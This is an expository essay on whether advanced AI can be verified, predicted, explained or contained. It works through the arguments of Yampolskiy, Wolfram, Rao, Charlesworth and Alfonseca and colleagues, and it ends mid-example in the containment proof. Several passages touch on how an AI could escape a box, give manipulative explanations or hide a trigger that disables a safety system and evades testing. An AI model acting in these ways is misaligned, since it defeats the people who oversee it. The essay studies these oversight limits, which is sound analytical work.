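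Mathematicians use this when a computer search is too complicated to trust. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) concerns the smallest circuits that can sort 11 or 12 values. The search program produces a certificate, a record that makes the answer easy to confirm, and a formally verified checker examines it. If a bug in the search produced a bad certificate, the checker would reject it. *ProofSketcher* (2026) splits the work the same way, with an untrusted language model proposing the outline of a proof. Checking also scales well. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "kiota"* records that one independent checker checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 37 minutes.

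Checking a proof can be easier than finding one, which weakens the common inference from the regress that only a superintelligence could verify a superintelligence. A system might find a proof by reasoning that no human could follow, but if it has to write the proof in small formal steps, a program of a few hundred lines can check them. This does not help supervisors that have to judge an AI's behaviour without a proof, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that every level in a chain of AI supervisors inherits the same undecidable problem.

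Software engineers call this approach proof-carrying code and use it for safety. The producer of a program supplies a proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. Englert and colleagues wanted the same from producers of AI systems. *Keel* (2026) puts a verified proof checker inside the core of the Linux operating system to check small programs that users load into it. Earlier versions of proof-carrying code required users to trust both the checker and its proof rules, and Keel removes both requirements.

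### What no kernel covers

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) raises the case of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication does not represent integer multiplication. The kernel would still accept valid proofs using that definition, but they would be about some other operation. The same problem occurs in software. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) explains that the program had two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One came from a requirement that nobody had written down, and the other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

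Mathematicians can usually settle such doubts by reading a few definitions, because they agree on what multiplication is. Nobody has a comparable definition of "does not harm people". A proof about an AI's effects also needs a model of the world the AI acts on. Seshia and Sadigh, whom Yampolskiy quotes, warn that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that such a model should include. They expect that a model permissive enough to allow for the gaps would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. Independent programs can recheck a proof that rests on such a model, but they will all rely on the same description of the world, so none of them will detect an error in it.

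## Whether a smarter agent can be predicted, 1993 to 2020 and since

Proving that an AI system will not harm people seems to require predicting what it will do. An argument older than Yampolskiy's theory of verifiers holds that people cannot predict the actions of an agent more intelligent than themselves. The argument began as a problem for writers. The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, opens with Vinge's recollection.

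In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem from fiction to forecasting. He expected machines smarter than humans to change the world so quickly that people would have to discard their old models of it. He reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge offered analogies for this, such as the rise of humankind among the animals, but no proof. He also made a prediction about superhuman AI when he argued against the idea of confining it. He asked readers to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape over several years of the prisoner's time, though he could not say how.

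### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, examined how someone can be confident that a smarter agent will succeed without being able to predict its actions. He imagines watching the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both players, the best one he can find himself. He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about the result of the game, and a loss would be evidence against it.

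Arbital makes the example more precise with two machines. A novice faces Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and assigns a probability to each move it might make. If there are 20 legal moves, the novice could give each one 5 percent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The novice therefore assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves on any single turn, but expects to do far worse against Deep Blue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is bad news for the novice because the machine has probably found something the novice missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which someone is less confident about an agent's exact actions but more confident about their result. It may not arise in very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses,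 where people already know the best play.

Predicting the result takes some knowledge of the agent's goal and abilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can drive there.

A commenter on the essay replied that this is not strange, because a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people visit. Unpredictable steps towards a predictable result are normal for any system that corrects its course towards a target, so they are not by themselves a sign of superior intelligence.

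But safety depends on how an agent reaches a result as well as on the result itself. A passenger who knows only that the driver will reach the airport in time does not know whether he will run a red light on the way.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yudkowsky and Arbital treated the unpredictability of smarter agents as a starting point for reasoning about them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented it as an impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof that superintelligent systems are unpredictable in this sense is by contradiction:

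1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

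The argument resembles Arbital's remark that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yampolskiy repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

This proof derives its contradiction entirely from the meaning of "smarter". Unlike Cohen's proof about viruses, it does not use computability theory. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as a related result, but no step depends on it.

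The conclusion that a person cannot predict every decision also means only that the person will get at least one wrong. Many others may be easy to predict. For example, a chess program with one legal move will play it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, knew their systems would try to win.

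### More time, or the program in hand

The third step, from equal decisions to equal intelligence, is the weakest. Suppose a chess program follows fixed rules and examines a hundred million positions before each move. A clerk who doesn't understand chess could predict every move correctly by working through the same positions by hand, given a copy of the program and enough paper. At one position a minute, without breaks, each move would take about 190 years.

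If intelligence includes speed, the clerk is not as smart as the program, and the proof concerns only predictions that arrive in time to be useful. But even someone who isn't clever could make those predictions by running the same program on a faster computer, which would produce each move before the original computer did.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a faster human mind, so a person with enough time could reach the same decisions. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in some deeper way, and Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight. A person may likewise never think of a superintelligence's plan, however long they have. But people, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions they do not understand, so a patient person who has the superintelligence's program can calculate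 what it will do.

Yampolskiy's proof is therefore convincing when the predictor has to work by unaided thought and at the system's own pace, but it does not rule out prediction by someone with the program and enough computing power. That person would still need the system's future inputs, including any random numbers it uses, and nobody can have future messages or sensor readings in advance. The same obstacle prevents people from predicting when a thermostat will switch on, so it is unrelated to superior intelligence.

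### From unpredictable actions to unsafe systems

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he thinks people can still aim for safer AI. His conclusion depends on the further premise that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without predicting its specific actions. Several of the works he draws on give reasons to doubt that premise.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and overturn the board. This prediction covers every possible game and depends on what the program can physically do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures after dominant AI arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought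 that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, and that much about the world they created could be inferred from their values.

Predictions from physical limits are stronger than Bostrom's forecast from values, because they hold whatever an AI wants, while his forecast depends on knowing its values. Yampolskiy objects that designers may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", and that most paths to a desirable state have undesirable side effects. This is a serious objection to judging safety by the goal alone, but it does not apply to guarantees that hold whatever path the system takes.

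An agent that builds a successor smarter than itself would need a guarantee of this kind. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that such an agent must approve the successor's design without knowing its exact actions. The agent could still try to establish a claim of the form "whatever action the successor takes, that action will have this property".

### Rule 30

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram holds that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome faster than by running them step by step. This argument against prediction does not depend on a gap in intelligence, because the limit would apply even to a superintelligence with the full program.

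*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates a reducible process with a colony that starts as one bacterium and in which every bacterium divides in two each generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2^n − 1 additions for n generations, or more than a billion for 30 generations, but doubling the total 30 times gives the same answer.

Wolfram's standard example of irreducibility is Rule 30, a recipe for colouring rows of black and white cells. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the whole rule is:

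| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As Tyler explains in *Wolfram numbers*, the rule gets its name from the bottom row, which is 30 when read as a binary number. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, with white cells on either side. The middle cells of these rows are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

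This central column looks random however far one follows it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black and that it had not started to repeat. The obvious way to find the nth cell is to colour every row up to the nth, which takes on the order of n² steps.

Wolfram drew his Principle of Computational Equivalence from many such experiments. The principle is, roughly, that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. If so, a predictor, even an AI, has no systematic advantage over the process it is trying to predict.

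Yampolskiy cites the idea as showing that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running it, and the essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* uses Wolfram's definition to discuss opaque AI systems. Yampolskiy also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who co-wrote the later containment proof, and who wrote that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Their claim is too strong, because Turing's result rules out only a single method that works for all algorithms.

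### What is proved about irreducibility

The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions: whether the central column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The third question is directly about whether a shortcut exists. Even if on the order of n steps are necessary, a method could still be far faster than the obvious one, finding the millionth cell in about a million steps instead of about a million million.

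Mathematicians have made some progress on the first question. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, but her argument does not extend to a single column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but does not rule out any longer repeating pattern.

Another recent result rules out some very fast shortcuts. In the Thue–Morse sequence, which another simple rule generates, the nth term depends only on whether the binary form of n contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A machine with two internal states can therefore find the millionth term by reading 20 digits. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to generate Rule 30's central column if it read the digits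 from last to first. The paper does not rule out larger machines or other methods, and it does not answer any of the three prize questions.

Experiments cannot settle the matter, because a pattern can look random for a long time and then stop looking random. Wolfram found a four-colour rule whose central column appears random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same value for at least a million more steps.

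The general principle is not proved either. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram neither defines precisely what it means to need "as many steps of computation" as the system itself nor gives a formal proof. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, and researchers have shown that a few cellular automata, including Rule 110, are Turing-complete. But ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete too, and many programs written in them are easy to predict. Complexity theorists have proved that some computational problems have no large shortcut, but this does not show that predicting a given AI system is one of them.

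Tabatabaei Ghomi tries several stricter definitions of irreducibility and concludes that it rules out prediction only if one demands perfect precision, coverage of every case or an unlimited time horizon. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells into larger blocks and found that some supposedly irreducible patterns then followed simple rules. However, an easy prediction is useful only if it concerns something people care about, and predictions about the larger blocks can be uninformative. One of the simple rules he mentions, Rule 0, turns every cell white.

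### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram argues that irreducible systems can still be predicted in some respects. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), he denies that AI can systematically "jump ahead" of such systems, but adds that each has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are aspects of its behaviour that people can work out with limited effort. In his view, science consists largely of finding these pockets.

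Some probabilities in Rule 30 can be calculated without running the rule. If each cell in the first row is independently black or white with equal probability, then every cell in every later row, even the billionth, is also black with probability one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this result, but its proof uses a lemma that is false when the two quantities it combines depend on each other. A sound proof uses the leftmost starting cell that can affect a given later cell. Changing that starting cell always flips the later one, whatever the colours of the other starting cells, so exactly half of the possible starting rows make the later cell black. This result does not give the colour of any cell when the pattern starts from a single black cell.

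A sorting program shows how a proof can cover every input to a useful program. Suppose the program goes through a list of numbers from left to right, and moves each number left until it meets one that is not larger or reaches the start.

1. The claim to prove is that once the program has dealt with the first k numbers, those k numbers are in ascending order.
2. The claim is true for k = 1, because a single number is always in order.
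3. Suppose that it is true for some k. The program moves the next number left past all the larger ones and stops. Every number to its left is now no larger, every number it passed is larger, and the others have kept their order. The first k + 1 numbers are therefore in order.
4. By induction, the claim is true for every k up to the length of the list, so the final list is in order.
5. The program only moves numbers, so the final list contains the same numbers as the original. It also stops, because each number moves a limited distance.

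A proof that a sorting program is correct guarantees that its output will be in order, whatever the list. Someone who has the proof but has not examined a particular list of a thousand numbers still cannot tell which of them will end up in the 500th place, or how many moves the program will make. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof is about one program.

Wolfram's later essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* gives a similar proof by induction that a small Turing machine adds 1 to every whole number. It also shows why testing is a poor substitute for proof, using another small machine that gives the right answer for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

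A process can look irreducible and still have a provable property. Wolfram shows that one cellular automaton always finishes doubling the length of a block of cells, even though the time it takes varies with the input in a random-looking way. The active region has a white edge that can only stay where it is or move left, so the pattern can never spread beyond it. The proof combines this with one further fact about the cells inside.

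He nevertheless considers a complete proof of correctness "essentially incompatible" with a program that does anything computationally significant. He reasons that if people could foresee everything a program does, they would not need to run it. This confuses knowing that an output is correct with knowing what it is. One could prove that a program follows Rule 30's table exactly and still have to run it to learn the colour of the billionth cell.

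Wolfram's doubts are stronger for neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing by hand. He thinks training assembles pieces of irreducible computation that appear to meet the training objectives, usually without producing a mechanism people can understand. He compares the result to a trained wild animal and does not expect anyone to be sure of anything about it. He bases this judgement on his experience with simple programs and offers no theorem about networks. Yampolskiy's 2026 demand for a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails likewise goes beyond his 2019 proof, which concerns specific decisions and does not rule out a guarantee that covers all of them at once.

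The surviving conclusion of these arguments is that people should not expect to predict a much smarter system's particular actions, at least in time to use the prediction. They may still be able to prove that all its actions have some property, depending on the property and on how the system is built. Designers can improve their chances by giving the system a boundary that is simple to analyse, like the white edge of Wolfram's automaton, even if they cannot follow what happens inside it. They cannot infer from irreducibility whether the properties needed for safety can be proved. Wolfram writes that the facts people can establish about a program may or may not be enough to guarantee the property they want.

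## Whether advanced AI can be explained and understood, 2014 to 2020 and since

People who cannot predict what an AI system will do may still hope to learn afterwards why it did it. An explanation could help an engineer trace the cause of an accident, or show a rejected borrower whether the lender's software was biased. Yampolskiy argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of advanced AI cannot be adequately explained.

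He makes two claims. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions no explanation can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. The definitions are nearly the same, but he argues for the first mainly from the size of the system and for the second from the limits of the human reader. He accepts that people can fully understand simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

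Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. A summary of the two most important facts would be readable but would leave out 98 others that contributed, and a decision based on the two alone might have been different. He concludes that explanations become harder to understand as they become more accurate, and that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

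That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a simpler system adds up points and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant's income and repayment record earn 100 points, and the other 98 facts could together subtract at most 40. "These two facts were enough" is a short and exactly true explanation. Another applicant's result may depend on small contributions from all hundred facts. In a neural network the facts interact, so it is harder to establish how much each could matter. Whether a short accurate explanation exists therefore depends on the decision. Yampolskiy uses the mathematics of compression to show that some decisions must lack one.

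### Why most strings cannot be compressed

Yampolskiy reasons that a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which shortens a file but lets a computer restore it exactly. A whole number can encode any decision, together with the data and model behind it, and some numbers cannot be compressed without loss.

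The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and it is the standard measure of how far the string can be compressed. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because few such records can be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

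A counting argument shows how rare compressible strings are:

1. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits.
2. A string that compresses by 10 bits or more has a program of at most 90 bits.
3. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^90 = 2^91 − 1 programs of at most 90 bits, and each outputs at most one string.
4. Fewer than 2^91 of the 2^100 strings therefore compress by 10 bits or more, which is less than one in 512.

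Fewer than one in 524,288 strings of 100 bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. At least one 100-bit string cannot be compressed at all, because there are 2^100 such strings and only 2^100 − 1 shorter programs.

This argument is about all possible strings, most of which look like the results of random coin tosses. The texts and photographs people compress every day are among the minority that have structure. Yampolskiy's argument shows that some conceivable decisions have no short exact encoding, but it does not show that any real system makes such decisions.

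He considers an AI that restricts itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that it would sometimes pass over the best decision, and that this could itself be dangerous. This is a real drawback, but designers may choose to accept it. A conservative verifier has a similar drawback because it rejects some safe programs.

### Chaitin's theorem

No algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit on theories whose proofs can be checked mechanically. If such a theory can express claims about complexity and proves no false ones, there is a number L, which depends on the theory, such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds L.

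1. Write a program that goes through all the theory's proofs in order. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "the complexity of s exceeds L", and outputs s.
2. Suppose the program needs 10,000 bits for the theory's rules and the search, plus a few dozen bits to write down L.
3. Choose L = 20,000. If the search succeeded, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would output a string with a proven complexity above 20,000.
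4. The theory would then have proved a falsehood, contrary to the assumption. The search therefore never succeeds, and the theory contains no such proof.

The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase of only 57 letters. Almost every string of a million bits has a complexity far above 20,000, so the theory can prove almost none of the truths of this kind. Stronger theories also have a bound, though it may be higher.

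The same reasoning applies to the function that a neural network computes. Finding a shorter program for that function proves that the network can be compressed, but no theory can prove, beyond its own bound, that a particular network cannot be compressed. Chaitin's theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that a particular AI system is beyond explanation and, if anything, makes that claim harder to prove.

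### Short programs that nobody understands

Compression is also a poor measure of understanding. The first billion cells of Rule 30's central column look random, but a few lines of code produce them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If someone can repeat its training exactly, the rules, training code and random seed determine every weight in the finished network. They are a short and exact description of the network, but reading them would not show a chess player why it chose a move.

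A table of a billion random numbers has no short description, but anyone can understand a program that looks up its answers in the table. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures "the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them". They proposed a separate measure for explanations that are hard to learn.

Yampolskiy, who repeated both claims in *On Controllability of AI*, suggests rating an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. He expects that people cannot understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high, and thinks the real barrier may be much lower. However, IQ ranks people against one another, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a score that nobody has.

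### Explanations as proofs

For his second claim, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Other proofs may be too long or too difficult for any person to follow. He points out that one can in principle convert a neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, but that this makes the network readable without making it understandable. Instead of giving a true explanation, an advanced AI could tell believable lies adapted to each listener's weaknesses.

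The chess example also counts against him, because the sequence of moves shows why the sacrifice is good without describing the program's weights or how it found the move. That is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept the move. If the explanation is a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm it even when no person can follow it. This does not help an accident investigator who needs to know how the system reached a bad decision, or anyone whose question has no formal statement.

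Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He maps an AI's decisions onto mathematical conjectures and its explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions are unexplainable because some true conjectures are unprovable. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve meaning, but his conclusion follows only if it does. A mapping that ignores meaning could match every decision to 2 + 2 = 4, which has a proof.

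Incompleteness does not rule out a proof that a program makes a given decision on a given input, because the proof can reproduce the program's finite run. Such a proof may still be far too long to read.

### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

Yampolskiy cites a more rigorous result by Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond. Charlesworth published the theorem in a logic journal in 2006 and explained it to AI researchers in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Roughly, if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about a program S, A can also deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

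S is any program that takes other programs as input and answers "halts", "does not halt" or nothing. It may often be wrong. A can be a person, a group or a machine, and it may also make mistakes. This avoids a weakness of Lucas's argument about minds and machines, which needs the mind to be consistent. But A's deductions about S have to be correct, and there are many of them. A must be able to prove:

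- that every output of S is an attempt to answer the halting question it received
- for every program P, whether S gives a wrong answer about P
- for every program P about which S gives an answer, what that answer is, if a proof exists

A must also be able to combine these results with a supplied set of true axioms in up to three elementary logical steps. All the proofs must be in a formal system that contains standard arithmetic and proves no false arithmetical statements.

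The proof is a diagonal construction that allows S to be wrong or silent:

1. Write a program S′ that asks S whether S′ halts and then does the opposite. If S never answers, S′ never halts.
2. S therefore either answers wrongly about S′ or does not answer. By assumption, A can prove whether S answers wrongly.
3. If S answers wrongly, A can prove which answer S gives, and so can prove that the other one is right.
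4. If S does not answer wrongly, then it does not answer at all, and A can prove that S′ never halts.
5. In both cases A settles a question that S does not.

Now suppose that S accurately simulates A. A would then settle a question that A does not settle, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no agent can make all these deductions about an accurate simulation of itself. To turn this into a limit on self-understanding, Charlesworth needs a further assumption from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

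Charlesworth describes his theorem as a limit only on an agent's deductive understanding of itself, but it also implies a limit on understanding others. If a superintelligence correctly answered every halting question that people could settle, people could not make all the deductions required to understand it, because they would then be able to settle a halting question that the superintelligence could not.

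The theorem sets a very high standard for understanding. To meet it for a one-line program that answers "halts" about every program, an agent would have to prove whether each answer is wrong. That would settle every halting question, and no mechanically checkable theory contains all the necessary proofs. By this standard, nobody who relies on such a theory understands even that one-line program. Charlesworth notes that he could greatly reduce the requirements, and the proof does use them only for S′. But with requirements that weak, the theorem shows only that an agent cannot settle one contrived question about its own simulation.

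Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself, but this does not follow for ordinary decisions. For example, a chess program that cannot settle Charlesworth's question can still show that its queen sacrifice forces checkmate.

### How much error a short explanation must contain

Charlesworth and Yampolskiy both require complete understanding. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks how inaccurate an explanation must be if it is simpler than the system it explains. Rao treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it.

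The shortest exact explanation is then as long as the shortest program for the system. Any significantly shorter explanation must give the wrong output for at least one input, since otherwise it would be a shorter program for the system. Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem. The theorem does not establish whether the wrong output is trivial or disastrous.

Rao makes a much stronger claim about random functions. Suppose a system gives a randomly chosen yes or no for each string of n bits, so that a full table of its answers has 2^n entries. Rao states as a theorem that, almost certainly, every explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. As stated, this is false for average error, because an explanation can store three quarters of the table and answer "no" everywhere else. It will then be wrong for about half of the missing quarter, or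 one eighth of the inputs. The calculation in Rao's proof supports the claim for explanations up to about a sixth as long as the table, so random functions do resist explanation. But nobody could train a system to predict their values on new inputs, so they are a poor model of AI that works on cases outside its training data.

Rao gives a method for explaining smooth functions with a guaranteed limit on the error. Suppose a system takes d numbers between 0 and 1, and its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. The method divides each number's range into m equal intervals, producing m^d cells, and records the system's output at the centre of each cell. For every input, the value recorded for its cell is within L√d/(2m) of the true output.

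With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.05, the method needs the following numbers of cells:

| Number of inputs (d) | Intervals per input (m) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 10 | 32 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

These figures are upper limits, and many functions have much shorter explanations. Rao also states a minimum error for every smooth function, but this is false for constant functions, which have short, exact explanations. A counting argument does show that some smooth functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

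Two other results are more encouraging. If a system has a thousand inputs but realistic cases vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent in Rao's bound falls from 1,000 to 10. An explanation can also cover just the neighbourhood of a single case, and if that neighbourhood is small enough, one number is sufficient. Rao claims that explanations of larger neighbourhoods are almost as short, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store the different values.

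Rao finally applies the theory to regulation and concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows with the system's complexity, but the bound it cites does not depend on complexity. A very complex function may stay within 0.001 of a constant, and the constant then explains it with an error of at most 0.001. The conclusion holds for functions that behave like random ones, but not for every complex function. Rao also argues, more modestly and correctly, that a rule demanding "full explainability" should specify how much error it allows.

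### Explaining one property

The explanations in Rao's theorems imitate everything a system does, at least for some range of inputs. Safety may require explaining much less. For example, a drug pump might look up each dose in a table of a billion random numbers, then replace any dose above 10 units with 10. No short program reproduces the table, but the last step is enough to prove that the pump never gives more than 10 units.

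Limits on compression do not rule out explanations of a single property, because a claim about one property leaves out most of the information about the system. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, however complex the system is. A proof of the answer may be long or may not exist, but the counting argument does not establish either.

An inexact explanation can also support an exact guarantee. If every value recorded in Rao's grid is at most 0.9, and the error is at most 0.05 for every input, the system's output never exceeds 0.95. A computer can check the cells, so no person has to read them. The method requires a proven value of L for the actual system, and a larger L requires more cells. With two inputs and L = 100, the grid needs about two million cells instead of 225.

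### Danger in the part left out

Any simplified explanation of an AI system may omit what makes the system dangerous. An explanation that is accurate on average gives little protection. Rao proves that the average error cannot exceed the worst error, but the worst can be far larger.

Suppose a program disables a safety system when its input is one particular 100-bit password and behaves well otherwise. The explanation "it always behaves well" is wrong for one input in 2^100, so its average error is practically zero, and random testing would almost certainly never find the exception. If the password is random, it adds only about 100 bits to the program's shortest description. An explanation could therefore capture all but about 100 bits of a system billions of bits long and still miss the password that triggers the unsafe behavior.

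Explanations restricted to realistic inputs have a similar weakness, because accidents and attacks often involve unusual inputs. If the AI writes its own explanations, it may also choose what to leave out. Yampolskiy warns that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation could not tell when it started giving wrong or manipulative answers.

This worry is decisive against explanations that are accurate only on average, but not against an error bound proven for every input, because the password would violate that bound. The bound still has to measure the right kind of error. For a drug pump, the difference between two doses reasonably measures harm. But for a system that writes medical instructions, "give the drug" and "do not give the drug" differ by only a few letters, so a proven limit on the number of wrong letters would not prevent a fatal mistake.

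## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained, 2016 to 2021

Limits on compression do not settle whether a program will harm people, because that question concerns only one property of its behaviour. In July 2016 Alfonseca and five other computer scientists posted a proof that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. They concluded that a superintelligence cannot be contained, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version of the paper in January 2021. Unlike Yampolskiy's arguments about prediction and explanation, which only borrowed from computability theory, the proof is a true reduction from the halting problem, and its central theorem is correct. How much it implies for real systems depends on what the paper means by containment.

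### Letting the system out of the box

The paper starts from Nick Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence. Some limit what the system can do, for example by boxing it in, running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Others try to give it good goals. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could isolate a system completely, but object that this would give up its enormous potential benefits. In the 2021 version, they therefore imagine a perfect box in which experts test the system and decide whether to let it out, and ask whether the experts could ever be sure that it is harmless.

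Two definitions make this precise:

- A superintelligent machine has a program R, takes an input D (the state of the world), and acts on the world according to the output R(D). R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any program.
- Such a machine is containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is "a reason to predict" harm to humans, and otherwise lets it act.

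The first definition sets no level of intelligence, so an ordinary computer connected to a robot arm meets it too. In the second, "a reason to predict" could mean no more than good evidence. The proof uses a stricter standard, which two functions express:

- Harm(R, D) outputs TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) consults Harm. It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

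Harm must always halt and give the correct answer. It must also harm nobody while it runs, and Alfonseca and colleagues infer from this that it has to simulate R in isolation. That does not follow, since a verifier can analyze a program's text without running it, but the proof does not need that inference.

### From halting to harm

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. It runs T on I and, if that run ends, calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. The construction is the same as in the reduction for computer viruses, with harm in place of infection.

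Theorem 1 is that the harming problem is undecidable:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any T and I, and compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)).
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to harm people, so the answer is TRUE.
4. If T never stops on I, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine, so the answer is FALSE.
5. The answer therefore reveals whether T stops on I, whatever T and I are. No algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

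For example, T could be a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It checks even numbers in order, finding 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on. If it finds a counterexample, it stops, and HaltHarm then harms people.

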